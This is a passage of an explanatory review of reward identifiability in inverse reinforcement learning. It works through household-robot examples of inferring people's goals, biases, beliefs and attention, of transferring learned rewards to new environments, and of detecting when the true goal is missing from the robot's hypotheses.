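Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most of us would find reasonable is longer than the odd ones, because it has to describe each of the person's biases in detail. For example, it must include why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with examples and present it as a conjecture. They prove their results about the odd explanations, but the proofs assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. In a contrived language, the reasonable explanation could be the shortest.

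A robot that knows nothing about the planner can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret.

They conclude that learning goals isn't hopeless, but that the robot needs some assumptions about people that it can't derive from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. Some of the research they review builds in specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infers the biases and the preferences together. Another method, which they call a promising first try, starts with a planner close to the Boltzmann model and adapts it to somebody who makes systematic errors. They are more sceptical of treating biases as the best use of limited thinking time in the environments where humans evolved. This approach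 seems extremely difficult to carry out, and it assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for.

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. But Armstrong and Mindermann point to studies in which these judgements differed between cultures, and in which people's statements about their own values depended on the order of the questions. A robot therefore can't treat one person's judgement as final, even when that person is judging themselves.

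In a kitchen, the robot can reasonably dismiss the second row of the table. The serious difficulty is people who make the same mistake every time. Suppose somebody eats biscuits every evening and regrets it every morning. A robot that expects only random slips will infer that they want biscuits, and will become more certain each evening. Asking them would help if the robot assumes that people usually say what they want. That assumption is also normative, because answering a question is another form of behaviour.

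### False beliefs, patience and changing goals

People act on what they believe about their surroundings, so a false belief can make one goal look like another. Suppose somebody has swapped the mugs and glasses between two cupboards, and a robot thinks there is a 30% chance that the person it is watching doesn't know. If the person opens the cupboard that now holds the glasses, the robot should be only 70% sure that they want a glass, assuming it thought both goals equally likely beforehand. If they close it and open the other one, they probably wanted a mug.

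Glass doors would remove that ambiguity, but they wouldn't help with beliefs about things the person can't see. Somebody may wash their mugs by hand because they enjoy it, or because they wrongly believe the dishwasher would crack the mugs. The robot could tell the person that the mugs are dishwasher-safe and see whether they start using the dishwasher. If they don't, they may enjoy washing up, or they may not trust the robot.

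Rawat and Rust explain why behaviour can't determine rewards, beliefs and patience together. In the example with the hall and the study, behaviour gives only two numbers, the probability of trying the door from each room. Even if we fix the reward for staying at zero, there are seven unknowns: two rewards, the discount factor, and the four probabilities the person assigns to ending up in the study, one for each action in each room.

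Economists often reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. If they instead know the reward, they can infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. Researchers could therefore use the direction of players' serves to infer how likely the players thought each serve was to help them win.

As in the maze with x and y, what a choice reveals about a person's goals also depends on their patience. Rawat and Rust report that researchers can identify the discount factor if the person's beliefs are correct and the rewards satisfy certain restrictions. Researchers can also identify both the rewards and the discount factors by observing people with different planning horizons. A robot that can watch only one person would need to rely on the restrictions or ask the person whether they would wait.

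A wrong assumption can fit the observed behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust give the example of a reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. With β = 1, this reproduces the behaviour exactly, because it makes every future state equally valuable. In the two rooms, it predicts that the person would still try the door from the hall 67% of the time if the door began to stick, whereas somebody who enjoys entering the study would try it 82% of the time. A second environment can expose this error, but only if the robot is right about the planner and the person's goals stay the same.

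A person's goals may change with the room. A bigger table, for example, might make somebody want to bake. If the robot allows goals to depend on the room without any limit, each room has its own unknown rewards, and the robot learns nothing by comparing rooms. It has to assume that some preferences carry over. The robot can also put the furniture back, and if the person's behaviour changes back too, that would suggest the room caused the change. But it still wouldn't know whether the table gave the person a new goal or made an old one easier to achieve.

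### Indifference and inattention

Demonstrations alone don't show whether a person neglected the laptop or doesn't care about it. Merker and colleagues express this by giving each feature its own level of attention:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …).

Here φ₁ is the first feature, w₁ is how much the person cares about it, and β₁ is how reliably they act on it. If either w₁ or β₁ is zero, the feature has no effect on their behaviour.

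In the tray example, somebody with weights (−1, 0, 0) who pays attention to everything behaves the same as somebody with weights (−1, −2, 0) who forgets about the laptop. Both take the shorter route in layout 3 about 73% of the time. In layout 2, both choose the three routes 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. They would behave identically in every other layout for as long as the second person forgot the laptop, but the second person would mind if a robot carried coffee over the laptop.

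Merker and colleagues therefore have the robot find features that the person may have neglected, and ask about them:

1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations. A feature that the person controls carefully should vary little.
2. It compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations, some of which attended to the feature and some of which ignored it.
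3. It finds the set of features that the person most likely neglected. A language model first removes features that wouldn't matter to a typical person in this task.
4. It names the neglected features, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.
5. It learns from both sets of demonstrations together. For the named features, it assumes low attention in the first set and high attention in the second. For the others, it assumes the reverse.

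High variation can't show whether the person was indifferent or inattentive, but the robot can use it to choose what to ask about. If the person thinks about the laptop and the distance from it still varies, the robot can infer that they don't much care about that distance.

The researchers first tested this on a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four relevant features, then up to five more in answer to the robot's questions. When one feature was missing, asking about the features the method identified worked better than asking about random ones. When two were missing, the size of the advantage depended on which two. With four irrelevant objects added, including an apple and a fork, the method still did at least as well as random questions. When the missing feature was height above the table, the robot did well from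 the start, because paths that satisfied the other three preferences also tended to stay low.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, showed the path it would take before asking, or named the feature it was uncertain about. When it named the feature, the learned reward improved by an average of 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of the test paths. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no explanation and by 0.016 when it showed its path.

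The improvement depended on the method's last step, which uses separate attention levels for the two sets of demonstrations. Without it, the result after an explanation also got worse, by 0.017. Assuming the same attention pattern in all three conditions removed the significant differences between them. However, only the explanation gives the robot good reason to assume it knows what the person was thinking about. People who watched the robot's path often misidentified the feature it had misunderstood.

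Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the participants' workload. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred seeing the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance. Some who liked seeing the path said it gave them something concrete to correct.

The study shows that a question can help people demonstrate a preference they had neglected. It doesn't show that the robot can recognise real indifference, because the researchers told every participant to care about all four features, and the robot always named the right one. Outside the laboratory, a question about the laptop may also make somebody think they ought to avoid it. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first check whether a feature matters, and ask for demonstrations only if it does.

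### Language and a language model's guesses

A person can often resolve these doubts with a sentence. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) combines demonstrations with spoken or written instructions. The robot receives 19 numbers, which describe the position and rotation of its gripper and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. If the user says "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which of these numbers matter. During training, the method changes the other numbers at random and penalises the reward function if its output changes. This makes the robot less likely to link the preference to something that happened to be nearby.

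An older method, which gave the instruction to the reward model without marking what was relevant, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well in simulation. On a real arm, using 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the new method's average regret was 44.8% lower than the older method's. With perfect marking, the reduction was 59.4%, so the language model's errors made the new method noticeably worse. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers the language model marked as relevant were irrelevant.

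Instructions can also be vague. If the user only says "Stay away", the language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what they meant. Across six preferences, its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. It usually suggested only one meaning, with an average of 1.12 per instruction.

Unlike an instruction, the model's suggestion comes partly from what people usually want. Suppose the user says "Stay away" and moves the arm away from both the laptop and the table edge, and the language model assigns a 90% probability to the laptop being what people usually mean here. If the demonstration is equally likely under both goals, the probability stays at 90%, even after a hundred more demonstrations of the same kind. The robot therefore chooses a goal that the demonstrations haven't identified. If the 90% is accurate, it will be wrong about one user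 in ten and will keep making the same mistake with that user.

If the user says "Stay away from the laptop", the robot learns something new about that user, because somebody worried about the table edge would be unlikely to say it. The robot also learns something new if the user moves the arm when the laptop is nowhere near the edge.

A language model's prior can still be useful because it supplies assumptions about which goals people tend to have, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that a robot needs some assumptions of this kind. But the prior works worst for people with unusual preferences, who would also benefit most from a robot that learns from them individually. Hwang and colleagues suggest refining the model's marks with human feedback and representing their uncertainty explicitly. The robot should also record which of its conclusions came from the prior, so that it can revise them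 when a person's actions suggest otherwise, such as moving the laptop away from the edge.

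## Deciding whether enough is known to act

A robot needs to know a person's goal only well enough to choose its own actions. Suppose it can't tell whether somebody wants to reach the desk or the window, and a box blocks the corridor that leads to both. Moving the box helps with either goal, so the robot can act at once. Its uncertainty matters when the remaining goals require different actions, which depends on where the robot will act as well as where it watched the person.

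### Checking whether the remaining rewards agree

For a reward built from features, the robot can reuse the rank test by adding the feature differences from the new layout to the table it built from the old layouts. If the rank stays the same, the new differences are combinations of the old ones, so every reward that fits a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour compares the new routes the same way.

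After layouts 1 and 2 of the tray example, the robot knew that w_length − w_laptop is 1 and that w_cup is 0, but it didn't know w_length or w_laptop individually. Suppose it now has to carry the tray itself through a room with two routes, whose features are (1, 3, 0) and (3, 1, 0). The second route scores higher by 2 × (w_length − w_laptop), which is 2 whatever the two weights are, so the robot can take it.

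In layout 3, the rewards that fit are (−1 + t, −2 + t, 0), where t can be any number. The longer route past the laptop beats the shorter one by 3t − 5, so the same robot should avoid the laptop if t is 0 and go past it if t is 2. The modest assumption that the person doesn't enjoy extra distance for its own sake is enough to choose between the routes. It means w_length is at most 0, so t is at most 1 and the shorter route wins by at least 2. The robot can therefore choose a route through this room even though it still can't identify the weights.

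### Comparing the worst losses

When the remaining candidates disagree, the robot can compare how much each plan would lose if it turned out to be wrong:

1. Keep the whole consistent set, or a varied sample of it.
2. Work out the best plan in the new layout for each member.
3. Score each plan under every member.
4. Under each member, subtract the plan's score from the best score. The largest of these differences is the plan's worst loss. Choose the plan whose worst loss is smallest.

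The first step is easy to skip because many algorithms return a single reward. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use least squares to pick one reward from all those that fit the behaviour. They state that this choice doesn't remove the ambiguity. Their guarantees cover how accurately the algorithm estimates the chosen reward, which may be far from what the person wants.

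Suppose two candidates remain and the robot can take route A or route B.

| Route | Score under candidate 1 | Score under candidate 2 | Loss under candidate 1 | Loss under candidate 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Route B is safer. At best, another observation would show that candidate 1 is true, and the robot would gain 2 by taking route A instead. If the robot would lose more than 2 by moving the furniture or interrupting the person, it should take route B without observing further.

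Taking probabilities into account lowers this ceiling. If candidate 1 has probability p, the robot loses 2p on average by taking route B and 3(1 − p) by taking route A. When p is 0.5, it takes route B and expects to lose 1, so a perfect answer is worth 1 on average. The ceiling is highest at p = 0.6, where it is 1.2. If the robot would take route B whatever an observation showed, that observation is worth nothing for this decision, although it may help with later ones.

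Planning for one candidate at a time can miss a good compromise. A route C that scored 9 under the first candidate and 6.5 under the second would be best under neither, but its worst loss would be only 1. The robot should therefore add compromises to its list, such as the best plan for the average of the remaining rewards. That plan has the lowest average loss, because a plan's average score equals its score under the average reward.

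The scores also need a common scale. An optimal person's behaviour doesn't reveal the units of the reward, so candidate 2's scores would fit the same observations if they were divided by ten. Route A's worst loss would then fall to 0.3, making route A look safer than route B. The robot can avoid this by expressing each loss as a share of the gap in score between the best plan and a baseline, such as doing nothing.

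*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, 2022) uses a normalised loss of this kind to let a robot decide when it has seen enough demonstrations. The robot computes its loss under the rewards it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities, and finds the value at risk, a loss it has only a small probability, such as 5%, of exceeding. It can stop asking for demonstrations once this value is below a tolerance. In a second version, the robot stops when it is confident that its policy improves on a baseline by a sufficient percentage. In simulations, asking for demonstrations from particular states reduced the number the robot needed.

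Bounding the value at risk is less cautious than bounding the worst loss. If a candidate with a probability of 3% implies that the robot's route will ruin a laptop, a 95% bound can leave out that loss. Like the margin guarantee for tabletop layouts, the bound holds only if the model of the person is right.

### Which uses tolerate which ambiguities

The same partial knowledge can be enough for one use but not for another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. A source of evidence is enough for a use if any two rewards that would produce the same evidence also produce the same result in that use.

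They find that almost every source they study is sufficient if the robot only has to behave optimally in the environment where it learned. The exception is a person who compares paths without making mistakes, because these comparisons reveal only the order of the person's preferences. Suppose a person ranks tea above water and water above nothing. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0. If the robot can either deliver water for certain or try for tea with a 50% chance of failing, the attempt is worth 5 under both rewards, but the water is worth 9 under the first and 1 under the second, so the best choice depends on which reward is correct. Boltzmann-rational mistakes would help, since their frequency shows how close two options are in value.

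If a robot's planner may miss the best policy, identifying that policy is not enough, because two reward functions can have the same best policy but different second-best ones. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that preserving the order of all the policies may be wise.

Rawat and Rust believe the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning is a model that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. The model had 360 million parameters, so the trips are unlikely to have determined each one separately. It probably helped that recommending routes on familiar roads doesn't require this.

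Ambiguity about the reward matters much more in a new environment if the reward can depend on how an action turns out. Suppose a door sticks half the time and the average reward for trying it is 4.5. This average fits a reward of 9 for getting through and 0 for failing, but it also fits −20 for getting through and 29 for failing. If somebody repairs the door, trying it is worth 9 under the first reward and −20 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can take any average value in the new environment. This problem disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, although the ambiguity from shaping remains.

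### Carrying a partly known reward into a third environment

Under that restriction, Rolland and colleagues prove exactly when watching a Boltzmann-rational person in two environments is enough for a third. The condition is

rank(M₁₂) = rank(M₁₂₃) − |S|.

M₁₂ is the stacked matrix from the two-environment test, and |S| is the number of states. M₁₂₃ adds a block of columns for the third environment and, for each action a, the rows [I − γ₁P_a, 0, I − γ₃P″_a], where the double prime marks the third environment. The third environment adds |S| unknown values. If the rank of M₁₂₃ is also |S| higher than that of M₁₂, watching the person in the third environment would reveal nothing more about the reward, so every reward that fits the first two environments gives optimal behaviour in the third. Otherwise, at least one such reward will lead the robot to behave suboptimally there.

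One test used a windy grid with 400 states, in which the wind pushes the agent an extra step and the agent can't influence the wind. No number of experts was enough to identify the reward, because an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal how much it likes something it can't influence. But with four experts, each facing a different distribution of wind directions, the condition held for new distributions. The reward recovered from those four was visibly wrong, yet a policy trained on it under an unseen wind distribution matched the optimal policy.

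A model of a company's investment decisions gave a similar result. The rank was 552, well below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues set the size of the random productivity shocks at 0.02 and 0.04 in the two observed environments, and the condition still held for a third environment with shocks of 0.6.

The third environment can also be the same room with a more or less patient person. After watching two people with different known discount factors, we can predict a third with any discount factor if one action's transition table commutes with every other action's, meaning that multiplying the two tables in either order gives the same result. An action that changes nothing always meets this condition, so the result covers any room where people can stay where they are.

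These successes depend on certain features staying the same in the new environment, including that the agent cannot influence the wind. In an earlier paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward carries over perfectly to every small change in the environment only if it is identified up to a constant.

### When two environments are barely different

A second environment can pass the rank test and still be too similar to the first for a robot with limited recordings to identify the reward reliably, as with the door that sticks only 1% of the time. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly the learned reward can then carry over to other environments.

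Their example can be adapted to the hall and the study. The person gets a reward of 1 for each step in the study. In the first environment, they end up in the hall three times out of four whatever they do, so their choices reveal nothing about their reward. In the second, they end up there one time in four, but one of their two actions raises that chance by, say, one percentage point if they take it in the hall. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the person takes this action in the hall about 49.8% of the time, while somebody with the opposite reward, who wants to stay out of the study, takes it about 50.2% of the time.

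The reward is identifiable according to the rank test, but the robot would need more than 100,000 choices to tell these two people apart reliably. If it settles on the wrong one and is later placed in an environment where it can leave the study at will, it will tend to leave when it should stay.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment hides a flat set of changes to the reward, namely its shapings. Adding a constant belongs to every such set, and the angle θ measures how far apart two of the sets are otherwise. It is zero exactly when the rank test fails. If a learned reward makes the person's behaviour in both environments optimal to within e, the policy it produces in any other environment loses at most

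e / (k × sin²(θ/2)),

where k depends on the model of the person and the size of the problem. At 10° this limit is about 33 times as large as at 60°.

The angle is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for guaranteeing a particular loss, because k can be tiny. For the usual entropy-based model, one factor in the limit is the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With five actions and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is 5¹², or about 244 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their results as sufficient conditions for the worst case, and leave open whether the constants can be improved.

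If a robot has watched behaviour in only one environment, the upper limit on its loss in a new one depends on the larger of two terms. The first shrinks as the learned reward fits the behaviour better, and the second depends on how much the new environment differs from the old. Once the second term is larger, more recordings of behaviour in the old environment don't lower the limit.

Their experiment used two experts on a windy grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. It then tested the learned reward with a south wind, and with no wind but the effects of the actions swapped. Stronger winds made the two training environments more different, and the reward carried over better to both tests.

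### When the true goal is not on the list

All of these checks compare the candidate goals with each other. If the person's true goal is not among them, route B could lose more than its calculated worst loss of 2, and both routes might lose 9.

More data can make a robot more confident in the wrong goal. Suppose a person guides a robot arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their body, but the robot's model includes only two goals, avoiding the laptop and staying low over the table. The path has a probability of 2% under the first goal and 1% under the second, so neither explains it well. Bayes' rule still rescales the goals' probabilities to sum to 1. If both goals started out equally likely, the robot assigns 67% to avoiding the laptop after one demonstration and 97% after five similar ones.

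In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot estimates β together with the weights. The paper fixes the overall size of the weights so that β has the same meaning for every candidate. If the person's behaviour looks nearly random under every candidate, the best-fitting β is always low, and the robot infers that its list of candidates may be incomplete. It can then stop and ask, or ignore the input. Ignoring it requires no extra rule when β is 0, because a Bayesian update then leaves the robot's beliefs about the weights unchanged.

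In one study, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had features for speed, distance from the laptop and height above the table. When people avoided the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct feature weights. When people kept the cup away from their bodies, which the model had no feature for, confidence was low for every candidate set of weights.

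Two further tests showed the method's limits. When the arm started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident in the wrong goal. Other people's paths from the same position did not avoid the laptop, and the robot's confidence in those cases stayed low. Scenes that separate correlated features can therefore help to reveal a missing goal as well as separate known ones. The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup low. The robot's feature rewarded lowering the cup to the table immediately, but people lowered it gradually, so single demonstrations looked like poor attempts at any goal, although all 12 together pointed to the right one.

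In a later study, 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it as it moved. The robot estimated its confidence from how efficiently each push changed one of its features. A sideways push, for example, is an inefficient way to lower a cup. When people corrected the cup's tilt and the robot had no feature for tilt, this robot ended up with significantly lower regret than one that learned from every push, though the method can't add the missing feature. When the robot did have the right feature, the two performed about equally well.

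A different warning sign appears when the robot has the right features but has assumed too narrow a range for their weights. Suppose it assumes that the weight for the laptop lies between −1 and 0, and the true weight is −3. Each correction then pushes its estimate towards −1. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) proves that its algorithm ends up on the boundary of the range it started with in such cases, and recommends checking how close the final estimate is to that boundary. A true weight that lies near the boundary would raise a false alarm.

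Poor fit can also have other causes. The cooking robot that detects changes of goal could mistake somebody making a dish outside its 30 recipes for somebody who keeps changing their mind. In their 2026 study, Ghose and colleagues plan to rely less on hand-written lists by generating plausible behaviour from demonstrations, language or vision-language models. Longer lists make omissions rarer, but Bobu and colleagues warn that a more expressive set of candidates can also fit input that should be flagged as a problem.

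### Checks before acting

The robot should first test its conclusions on a layout it hasn't learned from. It can set aside the recordings from one layout, learn from the others and predict what the person did in the layout it set aside. The test is informative only if the remaining candidate goals predict different behaviour in that layout. In the coffee cup study, a robot could have passed with the wrong goal if it had been tested only on scenes where avoiding the body also meant avoiding the laptop.

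The robot should then repeat the decision with different assumptions about the person's rationality, β. Suppose the two candidates for routes A and B start out equally likely, and the robot sees the person choose path X over path Y. Candidate 1 gives X a score 1 higher than Y, and candidate 2 scores them equally. With β = 1, the probability of candidate 1 rises to 59%, and route B still has the lower average loss. With β = 5, the probability rises to 67%, and route A has the lower average loss. The same observation leads to a different decision only because the robot assumed a more careful person. If the robot has no good evidence for that β, it can compare the routes by their worst losses, which still favour route B, or watch the person for longer. It should also repeat the decision with different discount factors.

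Finally, the robot should keep a record of the distinctions it has never tested. After layouts 1 and 2 of the tray example, it would contain the direction (1, 1, 0), which raises the weights for length and laptop together. Before choosing between two routes in a new room, the robot multiplies each entry of this direction by the difference between the routes in that feature, then adds the results. For the routes (1, 3, 0) and (3, 1, 0), the total is 2 − 2 = 0, so the untested distinction doesn't affect which route is better. For the routes in layout 3, the total is 1 + 2 = 3, so the robot must get another observation, make a defensible assumption or take the route with the smaller worst-case loss. The record should also include any corrections that no candidate could explain, since several in the same direction may be the first sign of a missing feature.
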